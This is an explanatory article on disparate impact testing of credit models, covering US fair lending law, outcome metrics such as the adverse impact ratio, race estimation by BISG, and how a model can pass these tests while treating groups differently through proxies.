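# Disparate impact testing of credit models, and why a model can pass while reasoning differently by group

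## What are lenders looking for when they test a credit model for discrimination?

A credit model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. It takes facts about the applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and produces a number called a credit score. The lender then either refuses everyone below a cutoff or charges low scorers a higher price. Lenders in the United States may not discriminate by race, sex or certain other characteristics, so banks test their models for discrimination as well as accuracy.

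Suppose a model estimates one applicant's chance of default at 4 per cent and another's at 7 per cent, and the lender approves anyone under 6 per cent. Only the first applicant gets the loan. If the lender raises the cutoff to 8 per cent, both get it, even though the model hasn't changed. A test that counts approvals therefore tests the model and the cutoff together.

Skanderson and Ritter (2014), in *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards*, describe card issuers that buy a generic score from a credit bureau and others that build their own. Some issuers automate nearly every decision. Others let software approve the strongest applicants and decline the weakest, and leave the rest to human underwriters. Automation makes it less likely that different loan officers will treat similar applicants differently, but a flaw in the formula affects every applicant.

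### What the law forbids

Two federal statutes bar discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing, including mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers credit of every kind, from credit cards to business loans. Mortgage lenders must comply with both. The detailed rules under ECOA make up Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes most of them. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), ECOA at first barred only discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Fair Housing Act has a similar list, which includes disability and family status.

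Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination under these statutes. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a manual that five financial regulators issued jointly, describes two couples who apply for car loans. The lender finds a bad mark in each couple's credit report. It discusses the mark with the non-minority couple, learns that a court had vacated the judgment against them, and makes the loan. It turns the minority couple down because of their report, without giving them a chance to discuss it.

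A difference in treatment is enough to show discrimination, unless the lender has a credible and legitimate explanation for it. Nobody has to prove that the lender was prejudiced. The minority couple in the example may have been poor credit risks, but it doesn't matter whether their bad mark was accurate, because the discrimination was in how the lender handled their application.

For a model, this doctrine is mostly a rule about inputs. Under the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, age is the only protected characteristic that a scoring system may use as a variable, and the system may not count an age of 62 or more against the applicant. The CFPB also says there that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment, but that a risk remains when a loan officer's discretion supplements the score.

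That is easy to accept for a short scorecard with a dozen point values. It is harder to be sure of when a model has hundreds of inputs, because some are likely to be proxies, which are permitted inputs, such as a home address, that carry information about a protected characteristic. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders test their models. They found that firms commonly screen the inputs for protected characteristics and for variables that correlate too closely with one. But under the current commentary, a neutral criterion counts as disparate treatment only if somebody designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people by group. A proxy that entered a model through automatic fitting, without anyone intending it, would seem to fall outside that wording.

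### Disparate impact, step by step

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice unintentionally disadvantages a protected group and either lacks sufficient business justification or has a less harmful alternative. The FDIC manual gives the example of a lender that has refused for ten years to make home loans of less than $60,000. The rule applies equally to every applicant, but it excludes a disproportionate number of minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of the houses where they live.

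Such a claim has three steps, which Skanderson and Ritter take from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a 1989 Supreme Court employment case. First, the claimant must show that an identifiable practice, here the $60,000 minimum, results in a substantial disparity. The lender must then offer a business justification, which might be that a small mortgage costs about as much to process as a large one and earns less. Cost and profitability can count, but the regulators' manual rules out hypothetical or speculative justifications. If the justification holds up, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice, which here might be a lower minimum combined with a processing fee, would serve the same purpose with less harm.

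With a credit model, the practice being tested is the model and its cutoff, or sometimes a single input. The lender's justification is that the model predicts default. A less discriminatory alternative (LDA) is another model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity.

A disparity alone does not break the law. Income, wealth and employment are related to the ability to repay, and they also differ on average between racial groups and between men and women, so a model can predict repayment accurately and still produce a gap. Skanderson and Ritter cite research by Avery, Brevoort and Canner in which about 62 per cent of African American consumers had credit scores in the lowest quarter of the distribution, against 20 per cent of non-Hispanic white consumers. If any gap were illegal, hardly any lender could use a credit score. Skanderson and Ritter read *Wards Cove* as requiring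 the claimant to show harm to qualified members of the group.

The order of the steps matters for testing because questions about justification and alternatives come up only after somebody has found a disparity. Skanderson and Ritter conclude that a model may present no disparate impact risk if it scores groups differently but the difference never reaches the actual credit outcomes. A lender that finds no gap in approvals or prices has little reason under this doctrine to ask how the model produced those outcomes.

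How far the disparate impact doctrine still applies is in dispute. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the CFPB removed it from Regulation B in April 2026, on the ground that ECOA does not authorise such claims, and that the National Urban League is among the plaintiffs challenging the change in court. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, states that the doctrine still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, where the Supreme Court upheld it in 2015, and to other loans under some state laws.

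### Two reviews of the same model

Banks also check their models because a model that misjudges risk loses money, a concern that has little to do with discrimination. Model validation is independent checking that a model is sound, performs as intended and is used within its limits. Bank regulators have published guidance on it for many years. The current version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, defines "model risk" as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using a model. Under that definition, wrongly turning down an applicant counts only to the extent that the mistake costs the bank money.

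A validator examines the model's design, assumptions and data, then checks its predictions, and the bank keeps monitoring the model once it is in use. The agencies ask for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get things changed.

Fair lending staff check whether a model discriminates. They look for protected characteristics and close proxies among the inputs, and they run outcome tests on the models that matter most to consumers. An outcome test is any test that compares a model's decisions, prices or scores across groups without looking at how the model produced them.

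The two reviews overlap. Skanderson and Ritter describe a lender that builds a model on data from borrowers with good credit and then uses it on borrowers with poor credit. A validator should object, because variables that predict default in one population may predict it badly in the other. The flaw can also create a disparate impact if the variables missing from the model matter more for one racial group than for another. Validation also affects the lender's legal defence, because the business justification for any disparity weakens when a model loses predictive power over time.

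Different people usually review a credit model for performance and for bias. In the banks that Black and colleagues studied, data scientists on the business side, known as the first line of defence, build the models, and a separate second line tests them for bias. Model risk staff, who care mainly about performance, are a third group, and their aims can differ from those of the fair lending staff. If a candidate model narrows the gap between groups but predicts slightly less well, fair lending staff will consider it an improvement and model risk staff will not. One engineer told the researchers that the two sides had to "hash it out".

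Skanderson and Ritter wrote in 2014 that fair lending specialists were often not deeply involved in model governance and did not always have the statistical training to evaluate models fully. Banks then discovered problems after a model was in production, when fixing it was expensive. The two recommended building fair lending checks into the existing model governance process.

### Why the builders do not see race

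At many banks, the people who build the models are not given demographic data, partly because the lender often does not have it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a guide for its examiners, explains that a creditor generally may not ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Exceptions include monitoring of home loans and certain tests that a lender runs on itself. If a lender may gather information only for such a self-test, it cannot use that information to judge who is creditworthy. For credit cards and car loans, testers therefore commonly have to estimate an applicant's race from name and address.

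Banks also keep race data from modellers out of caution about disparate treatment. Modellers who never have the data cannot put race into a model, and the bank can point to that fact later. Several people whom Black and colleagues interviewed described such a firewall, and in some banks it also hid the test results. One engineer explained that when a model did badly on disparate impact, its builders were told to change it but could not see the analysis, so they did not know what to change.

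This arrangement makes it harder to check whether a model treats groups alike. The people who understand the model best do not see its results by group, so they have to explain it to the people who do. A lawyer in the same study said that explaining a model to another team well enough for them to test it takes a lot of time. Comparing approval rates requires only the model's decisions and an estimate of each applicant's group, but checking whether the model weighs the same facts in the same way for everyone requires someone with both the group data and a working knowledge of the model. Such a person is hard to find under a strict firewall.

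### Two meanings of "outcomes analysis"

In model validation, "outcomes analysis" means comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. The Federal Reserve guidance uses the term in this sense. Outcomes analysis is easy to confuse with an outcome test for discrimination, but it doesn't involve comparing groups.

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans and its model predicts that 5 per cent of the borrowers will default. If 490 of them do, the prediction was close and the model does well on outcomes analysis. The same lender may have approved 72 per cent of the men who applied and 54 per cent of the women, but the validator's calculation would not show this because it doesn't separate people by sex. A lender that chose borrowers by lottery would approve roughly equal shares of men and women and pass a test that compares approval rates, even though the lottery results would have no relation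 to repayment. Outcomes analysis is also limited because a lender observes repayment only from the people it lent to, so it can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

Skanderson and Ritter suggest combining the two ideas by comparing, for each group, the ratio of borrowers who repaid to borrowers who did not at each score. This shows whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group, which neither an approval count nor an accuracy check can establish alone. The test still uses only scores and repayment results.

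Disparate treatment means treating similar applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race. The CFPB commentary's examples include a lender that demands more documents from a minority applicant than from a similar non-minority applicant, and one that relaxes its standards only for the non-minority applicant. A lender could do such things and still end the year with equal approval rates if enough other decisions went the opposite way. Likewise, a model could approve 60 per cent of each group whether it assessed the two groups in the same way or differently, so passing an outcome test doesn't show which it did.

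## How is a disparate impact test calculated, and what does a pass show?

The simplest outcome test needs only two approval rates. Suppose that 1,000 people from a protected group and 1,000 from a comparison group apply for the same loan. The lender approves 450 people from the protected group and 600 from the comparison group. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's approval rate:

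AIR = 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75

An AIR of 1 means equal approval rates, and a lower figure means the protected group is approved at a lower rate than the comparison group. The comparison group is usually men or non-Hispanic white applicants.

A credit model's AIR depends on the lender's cutoff score. *What Is disparate impact testing?* (2023), an explainer from the consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA), gives an example in which 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another pass a cutoff score of 600, for an AIR of 0.6. CRA also describes plotting the ratio at every possible cutoff, which matters most when a lender uses the same score at several points in its application process.

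The result also depends on whether the tester counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 95 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of the protected group has an AIR of about 0.95, which looks close to parity. But it refuses 5 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the protected group, so protected applicants are twice as likely to be refused. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) describes CFPB underwriting reviews that looked at denial rates.

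Scores, interest rates and credit limits aren't yes-or-no decisions, so testers compare their averages. The usual measure is the standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (protected group's average − comparison group's average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the figures spread around their average. If the protected group averages a score of 640, the comparison group averages 670 and the standard deviation is 100, the SMD is −0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a tester compare models that use different scales. According to CRA, some practitioners look harder at a model when the SMD is above 0.3 or below −0.3. Because the SMD compares averages, it can miss a difference near the cutoff. If two groups have the same average score but one has more people at both extremes, a high cutoff will favour that group.

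### Comparing applicants with similar credit

These calculations leave out everything about the applicants except their group. Suppose the lender in the first example sorts applicants into a strong and a weak credit band, and approves 80 per cent of the strong band and 30 per cent of the weak band, whatever their group. If 600 of the comparison group's applicants are in the strong band but only 300 of the protected group's are, the lender approves 600 applicants from the comparison group and 450 from the protected group. The overall AIR is again 0.75, but the AIR within each band is 1.

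A regression makes this kind of adjustment for many credit factors at once. For approvals, testers typically use a logistic regression, which relates the odds of denial to the applicant's group and credit:

log(odds of denial) = a + b·G + c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + …

G is 1 for a member of the protected group and 0 for a member of the comparison group. Each X is a credit factor, such as debt relative to income. The number b measures the difference between the groups that the credit factors don't account for. In the example, b is about 0.61 when the regression contains no credit factors, so the protected group's odds of denial are 1.83 times the comparison group's. When the regression includes the credit band, b is 0.

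Skanderson and Ritter describe this regression as a check on human underwriters' decisions, and note that analysts tend to exclude fully automated decisions. Even a clearly positive b is only a reason to look further, because underwriters weigh facts against each other in ways that are hard to capture in a regression. For example, an old bankruptcy may count for little if the applicant has since rebuilt a good record. Reviewers therefore examine individual files. They might compare minority applicants who were refused despite good odds of approval in the regression with similar non-minority applicants who got the loan.

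*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points out a deeper problem with using the regression on an automated model. If the model doesn't use race, and the tester controls for every input it does use, those inputs already explain the decision. The regression will correctly find that race has no effect, even if some of the inputs are close proxies for it. If the tester leaves some inputs out, b may pick up their influence and make the model look more or less discriminatory than it is. Online lenders may use thousands of inputs, so an outsider will rarely have them all. A model that leaves race out will therefore almost always pass a fully controlled regression, so a pass is weak evidence of fairness.

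People who test models disagree about how much to control for. Caro and colleagues cite the law firm Relman Colfax, the independent monitor of the online lender Upstart, for the view that AIR and SMD should be calculated without controls. A control can hide the practice being tested. If a model marks down applicants from certain ZIP codes and the tester compares applicants only with others from the same ZIP code, the results won't show the resulting harm. But a comparison without controls mixes the model's effect with differences in the applicants' finances, and Skanderson and Ritter read the law as requiring harm to *qualified* members of the group. It seems reasonable to run both versions, since if a gap vanishes after controlling for one variable, that variable is worth examining.

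### How large a gap counts?

Any two groups of applicants will have slightly different approval rates, so testers need some way to decide which gaps deserve attention. Statistical significance concerns whether chance could plausibly have produced the gap. For two approval rates, the standard calculation is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the overall approval rate. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above about 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 5 per cent of the time. "Chance" here refers to which people happened to apply, since an automated model makes no random decisions.

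Practical significance concerns whether the gap is big enough to matter to anyone. The AIR is a rough measure of that, and it can disagree with z in either direction:

| Approval rates (comparison, protected) | Applicants in each group | AIR | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 45% | 1,000 | 0.75 | 6.7 |
| 60%, 54% | 1,000 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| 60%, 45% | 40 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 60%, 59% | 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.6 |

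With 1,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 60 and 45 per cent give a large gap that chance can't reasonably explain. Rates of 60 and 54 per cent give an AIR of 0.90, which many testers would pass, but chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. A small lender with 40 applicants in each group could have an AIR of 0.75 by chance. For a very large lender, a difference of one percentage point is statistically significant.

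The best-known threshold for a large gap is 0.8, the "four-fifths rule" from employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted it in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (EEOC, 1978), which cover the tests and other methods that employers use to choose workers. Under the guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as adverse impact.

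Lenders who borrow the benchmark often compare each protected group with a fixed comparison group, while the guidelines use whichever group has the highest rate. If a lender approves 66 per cent of Asian applicants, 60 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants, the AIR for Black applicants is 0.83 against white applicants, which passes, and 0.76 against Asian applicants, which fails.

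No financial regulator has adopted the four-fifths threshold as a rule for lending. In 2014, Skanderson and Ritter found no federal guidance on how to test a scoring system for disparate impact or how large an impact had to be to count. In 2023, CRA reported that regulators had set no threshold, and that some practitioners looked more closely when the AIR fell below 0.8 and others when it fell below 0.9. The employment benchmark may itself be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission is close to rescinding decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring and has sent the proposal to the White House for review.

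Skanderson and Ritter tie practical significance to the harm a score does to members of the group, so a lender can't settle it by picking a ratio. A tester might check whether minority applicants are refused more often or charged higher interest rates than other applicants of the same risk, or whether the score sends more of them to a stricter manual review. In the example with an AIR of 0.90, 60 more people would have got the loan if the lender had approved both groups at the same rate.

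### Estimating race from a name and address

All of these formulas require the tester to know each applicant's group. Mortgage lenders record applicants' race and sex, but for most other loans the tester has to estimate them. The most common method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighborhoods.

In a simplified case with only two groups, suppose 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are white. Suppose also that a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live on the applicant's block. BISG multiplies the 40 by four, which gives odds of 160 to 60, or a probability of about 73 per cent that the applicant is Black. The tester can then count the applicant as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one, or assign the more likely label. Testers usually infer sex from first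 names.

The method makes mistakes in both directions, and it can't classify some people. Skanderson and Ritter note that analysts typically label people "indeterminate" and leave them out if they live in a racially mixed area or have a surname that isn't strongly associated with one group.

Mistakes in assigning people to groups tend to shrink the measured gap. The lender in the earlier example approves 60 per cent of the comparison group and 45 per cent of the protected group. If one in five people under each label really belongs to the other group, and the mistakes are unrelated to credit, the tester will measure approval rates of 57 and 48 per cent. The AIR rises from 0.75 to 0.84, and a model that would have failed the four-fifths benchmark passes it. The z formula doesn't account for these mistakes, because it treats everyone's group as known.

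In practice, BISG's mistakes are probably related to credit. A Black applicant in a mostly white suburb is harder for BISG to identify than one in a mostly Black neighbourhood, and the two applicants' finances may differ too. Caro and colleagues cite research in which race was still related to the outcome among people with the same name and location, which can lead a tester to understate disparities. In 2015 the Republican staff of a House committee called BISG, the CFPB's method, less accurate than the alternatives and prone to significant error. Regulators have still used it in enforcement cases for years, and a tester who doesn't have applicants' recorded race has few better options.

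An alternative to guessing each person's race is to compare areas. Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, relate the credit scores of about 500,000 people in North Carolina to the racial make-up of their ZIP codes. They use figures for mortgage applicants as well as residents, because an area's credit applicants may not resemble its residents. Such evidence has failed in court before. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil* (1980), the plaintiff charted the company's acceptance rates for credit applications against the non-white share of each Atlanta ZIP code, and the court held that she had not made even an initial case.

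### Equal approvals with unequal accuracy

If a lender knows everyone's race and approves exactly the same share of each group, its AIR is 1. Caro and colleagues show how little this can mean with a hypothetical lender that uses highly accurate risk scores for one group and flips a coin for the other.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would repay, and the lender approves 500 from each. In a group scored perfectly, all 500 who would repay get loans. In a group chosen by coin flip, only about 250 of them do, and the other 250 or so loans go to people who will default. The coin flip harms that group in two ways, because about half the applicants who would repay are denied credit, and others take on debts they can't pay.

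Caro and colleagues call this "differential validity". They measure it mainly by comparing approval rates among the people who would repay, which in the example are 100 per cent and 50 per cent. The coin flip is hypothetical, but they cite Blattner and Nelson's finding that credit scores are statistically noisier for minority consumers, mostly because those consumers have shorter or thinner credit histories. They also argue that ECOA supports their concern, since its stated purpose is to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers".

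However, their measure can differ between groups even when the score is equally accurate for both. If more of the good borrowers in one group fall just short of the cutoff, that group will have a lower approval rate among people who would repay. A tester would need other evidence to tell whether a gap comes from this or from a score that is less accurate for one group.

CRA describes two such checks. The first measures how well the score ranks people within each group, usually by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above a randomly chosen defaulter, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second compares default rates among people with similar scores. In CRA's made-up example, one group defaults more often than the other in every tenth of the score range, with rates of 20 per cent and 15 per cent in the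 highest tenth. The score underestimates that group's risk and so favours it, even though its AIR may be below 0.8.

Making a model more accurate for a group can also widen the gap in approvals. Caro and colleagues give the example of a lender that gets new data. It then refuses three people from a group whom it used to approve, and approves two whom it used to refuse. The group's approval rate falls, but more of its good borrowers get loans. Utility payment records might have this effect. They could identify reliable payers who have no ordinary credit history, but rates of late payment also differ by race.

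To see how the two goals can conflict, Caro and colleagues simulated a lender choosing among 81 possible new variables. Many narrowed the accuracy gap but widened the approval gap, so a lender concerned only with approval rates would hesitate to use them. Because the data were simulated, the results show that the conflict can arise but not how common it is. They propose that regulators state how much of one gap a lender may accept to reduce the other, and that lenders apply that limit when they search for less discriminatory alternatives.

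### The loans that nobody made

A lender with the coin-flip problem would see 250 defaults among its 500 loans to the second group, but it would never learn that 250 of the people it turned away would have repaid. This gap in the repayment data matters most for a group that the lender often refuses.

Caro and colleagues suggest four ways to fill this gap. The easiest is to look at the refused applicants' other debts. Someone who couldn't get a credit card may have a student loan, and credit bureau data show whether they kept up with it. But people default at different rates on different kinds of loan. If one lender's refused applicants mostly have car loans and another's mostly have credit cards, the two lenders will look different even if they make identical decisions.

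A regulator could also check how refused applicants did with a competitor that offered the same product. Caro and colleagues like this partly because it would encourage lenders to look for good borrowers among the applicants their rivals refused.

The most reliable method is an experiment in which the lender approves a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. These people asked for the loan, so nobody is forcing credit on them, and Caro and colleagues suggest that regulators could bar the lender from reporting or collecting on any defaults. The lender would bear the losses, but many lenders already run random trials to check their underwriting. Finally, a regulator could run each lender's model on a standard set of applicants, much as it runs stress tests on bank capital. Building that set would take work, since it would have to represent the people who really apply.

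### Comparing profits instead of approvals

Coots and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties in an audit of a large US online lending platform by comparing the returns on its loans to different groups. The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker. Lenders charge riskier borrowers more, and if a lender estimates risk correctly, the extra interest should roughly cover the extra defaults. Loans to every group should then earn about the same return. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk.

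The main data were 79,251 three-year personal loans that the platform made in 2019, with every borrower's monthly repayments. Software made all the approval and pricing decisions. The platform estimated race with BISG and gender from first names. Coots and colleagues added up the payments for each group and calculated the internal rate of return, which is the annual discount rate at which the repayments are worth the amount lent. A lender that lends $1,000 and gets back $1,080 a year later has a return of 8 per cent.

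| Borrowers | Average interest rate (APR) | Default rate | Annual return to lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers paid 0.8 percentage points more than white borrowers, but the returns suggest this was not enough to cover their higher losses, so the platform's pricing favoured them relative to their risk. Women paid about the same as men, although they defaulted less often. A comparison of prices alone would miss both patterns because it doesn't account for risk.

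Default rates alone wouldn't have settled this, because they can differ between groups that a lender holds to the same standard. Suppose a lender judges risk perfectly and approves everyone whose chance of default is below 10 per cent. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk near 2 per cent and most in another near 8 per cent, the two groups' default rates will differ widely. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Comparing returns reduces it, because the interest rate already reflects each borrower's estimated risk.

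The comparison assumes that the lender wants the same return from every borrower, but this platform set higher target returns for riskier loans. Its average targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest, however, so this policy should have made their loans *more* profitable. Coots and colleagues also checked whether Black and male applicants were better at shopping around and turning down bad offers. They estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and found a similar pattern.

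The most likely explanation is that the platform misjudged risk. It withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same inputs, without race or gender. Their model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's interest rates give some support to this explanation, because among borrowers with the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. This evidence about the platform's model is good but indirect.

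When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, its estimates matched actual defaults in every group. Using such a model would be illegal. It would have cut approvals of Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raised those of white, Hispanic and Asian applicants by about 1 point. This would have lowered the AIR for Black applicants, so the lender would have looked worse on the most common test even though the change equalised pricing for risk.

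The audit covers one lender, and its group labels are estimates. Three-year loans from 2019 also ran through the pandemic, which could have changed some groups' returns if it hit them harder than others, even if the original prices were sensible. But Coots and colleagues cite other studies in which credit scores underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women, which makes it less likely that the audit's findings are a fluke.

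The profit test also covers only the loans a lender made. Coots and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses a random subset of its minority applicants and offers fair prices to the rest. The lender would pass because its returns would be equal across groups, though comparing approval rates might well reveal the discrimination.

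## How can a model pass and still reason differently by group?

A credit model's reasoning is the way it gets from an applicant's details to a score or decision. People who say that a model reasons differently by group can mean three things:

- The model applies different rules, so two people with the same finances can get different decisions because they belong to different groups.
- The model applies one rule to everyone, but different features decide the result. Most people in one group might qualify because of their income, and most people in another because of their credit history.
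- The model holds information about group in its internal calculations, but this information doesn't affect ordinary decisions.

Human loan officers could differ in the same ways. One officer holds men and women to different standards, asking men for a high income and women for a long job record. A second holds everyone to the same standard, accepting either a high income or a long job record, and finds that men more often qualify on income and women on job record. A third also holds everyone to the same standard, noticing each applicant's sex but ignoring it.

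### Two rules with the same results

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, half the applicants have a high income and half have a long credit history. Income and credit history are unrelated, so each of the four combinations describes 250 people per group. The lender approves everyone in group A with a high income, everyone in group B with a long credit history, and no one else.

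| Applicants (250 of each in both groups) | Share who would repay | Decision in group A | Decision in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, long history | 95% | Approve | Approve |
| High income, short history | 85% | Approve | Refuse |
| Low income, long history | 85% | Refuse | Approve |
| Low income, short history | 60% | Refuse | Refuse |

The lender approves 500 people from each group, so the AIR is 1. In both groups, 90 per cent of the approved borrowers repay. The lender also makes errors at the same rates in each group, refusing about 45 per cent of the people who would repay and approving about 27 per cent of those who would default. If it charges everyone the same price, it earns the same return on both groups.

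Yet half of each group would get the opposite decision under the other group's rule. In group A, the lender rejects 250 people with a long history and a low income whom it would have approved in group B. It also approves 250 people in group A whom it would have rejected in group B.

Controlling for credit factors doesn't necessarily reveal the different treatment. Among applicants with a high income and a short history, the lender approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B. It does the reverse among those with a low income and a long history. These differences cancel out, so a regression of approvals on group, income and history gives a group coefficient of zero (b = 0). A tester would find the differences only by allowing the effect of income to vary by group. Sorting applicants by risk fails as well, because those with only a high income and those with only a long history have the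 same 85 per cent chance of repaying, and the lender approves half of these people in each group.

A model validator would have little to object to. If the lender wants to make 500 loans in each group and knows only applicants' income and history, no rule can achieve a repayment rate above 90 per cent. A search for a less discriminatory alternative wouldn't help either, because there is no disparity to reduce.

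The example also works with less tidy numbers. If 88 per cent of people with only a high income repaid, and 82 per cent of people with only a long history, the repayment rates among approved borrowers would be 91.5 per cent in group A and 88.5 per cent in group B. With 500 loans in each group, that gap isn't statistically significant (z is about 1.6).

The example also passes a calibration test, which checks whether people with the same score carry the same risk in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show why this guarantee is weak by describing a bank that scores people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier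 areas. Comparing approval rates would probably expose this bank but not the lender with two rules.

### How a model can do this without seeing group

The lender above has to know each applicant's group, but a model can apply the same two rules using a proxy. Suppose everyone in group A lives in the east of a city and everyone in group B lives in the west. A decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, could first split applicants by whether they live in the east, then use income to decide on those who do and credit history to decide on those who don't. It would make the same decisions as the lender, even though group isn't one of its inputs.

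Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, state this in general terms. Let x stand for the permitted inputs and z for group. If some calculation g recovers group from the permitted inputs, so that z = g(x), then a model can reproduce any rule f that uses group:

f(x, z) = f(x, g(x))

The right-hand side contains only permitted inputs, but Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be no less legally suspect than the left-hand side.

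A model's inputs rarely identify group exactly, but the model can still pass while reasoning differently by group. Suppose a tenth of each group lives in the other group's half of the city, and where people live is unrelated to their finances. The decision tree still approves half of each group, though it applies the rule meant for the other group to a tenth of the people. Removing the address may not solve the problem, because several weaker proxies together can reveal group even when no single input does.

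Ordinary fitting could produce such a model without anyone intending it. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a feature can predict the outcome better in one group than in another. If income predicts repayment better in group A and credit history predicts it better in group B, a flexible model becomes more accurate by weighting them differently for each group, and it will use a proxy for group if it has one.

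In such cases, applying a single rule to everyone can cause the harm. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering while the less talented go into finance. In the rest of the population, the reverse is true. An organisation that doesn't know this and recruits for economics could choose equal shares of both groups, yet it would pick the wrong people from the minority because it ignores group membership.

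### Training a model for equal outcomes

Developers can also push a model towards using proxies by training it to equalise outcomes. One common method adds a penalty for any gap between groups to the usual penalty for wrong predictions:

total penalty = prediction errors + λ × (average score in group A − average score in group B)²

λ sets how much weight the gap gets in training. The developer uses each person's group to calculate the penalty during training, but the finished model doesn't take group as an input. Lipton and colleagues call methods of this kind "disparate learning processes". The model can close the gap only through its permitted inputs, so an input unrelated to the outcome becomes useful for closing the gap if it is more common in the lower-scoring group.

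In their main example, Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that had always hired on work experience alone. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, so the employer had hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which was irrelevant to the job. The researchers trained a model on 70 per cent of 2,000 simulated people, using a published method for equalising hiring rates, and gave it only experience and hair length as inputs. The model hired men and women at nearly the same rate by favouring applicants with long hair.

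Suppose women's hair is 12 centimetres longer on average. If the model counts each centimetre of hair as half a year of work, the six-year gap in average experience disappears. A man with 6 years of experience and 30 centimetres of hair then scores 21, while a woman with 12 years of experience and 5 centimetres of hair scores 14.5. In the simulation, the trained model rejected several women with at least 12 years of experience because their hair was short, even though the old rule would have hired them.

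Lipton and colleagues call the hair example a toy example. They also tried the method on records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so they added bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. Among the applicants they held back for testing, training for parity turned 43 acceptances into rejections. Five of those 43 were women whose other details, such as country and research interests, were more typical of men. Many of the applicants who gained were men whose details were more typical of women.

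The effect was small. The available details predicted gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59, and the method left about 4,000 decisions unchanged. It raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 0.71 to 0.78, still below the four-fifths benchmark. On a public data set of 30,000 credit card customers, the same method reduced accuracy from 82 to 74 per cent and slightly widened the gap between men and women. These experiments show that training for parity can harm some of the people it is meant to help, but they don't show that this happens in many working credit models.

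Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found a much larger effect in neural networks that classify celebrity photographs. They trained the networks to predict labels such as "attractive" or "smiling", varying the penalty for gaps between groups. In 71 of 72 experiments, the larger the penalty, the more accurately they could usually read a person's group from the network's final internal layer.

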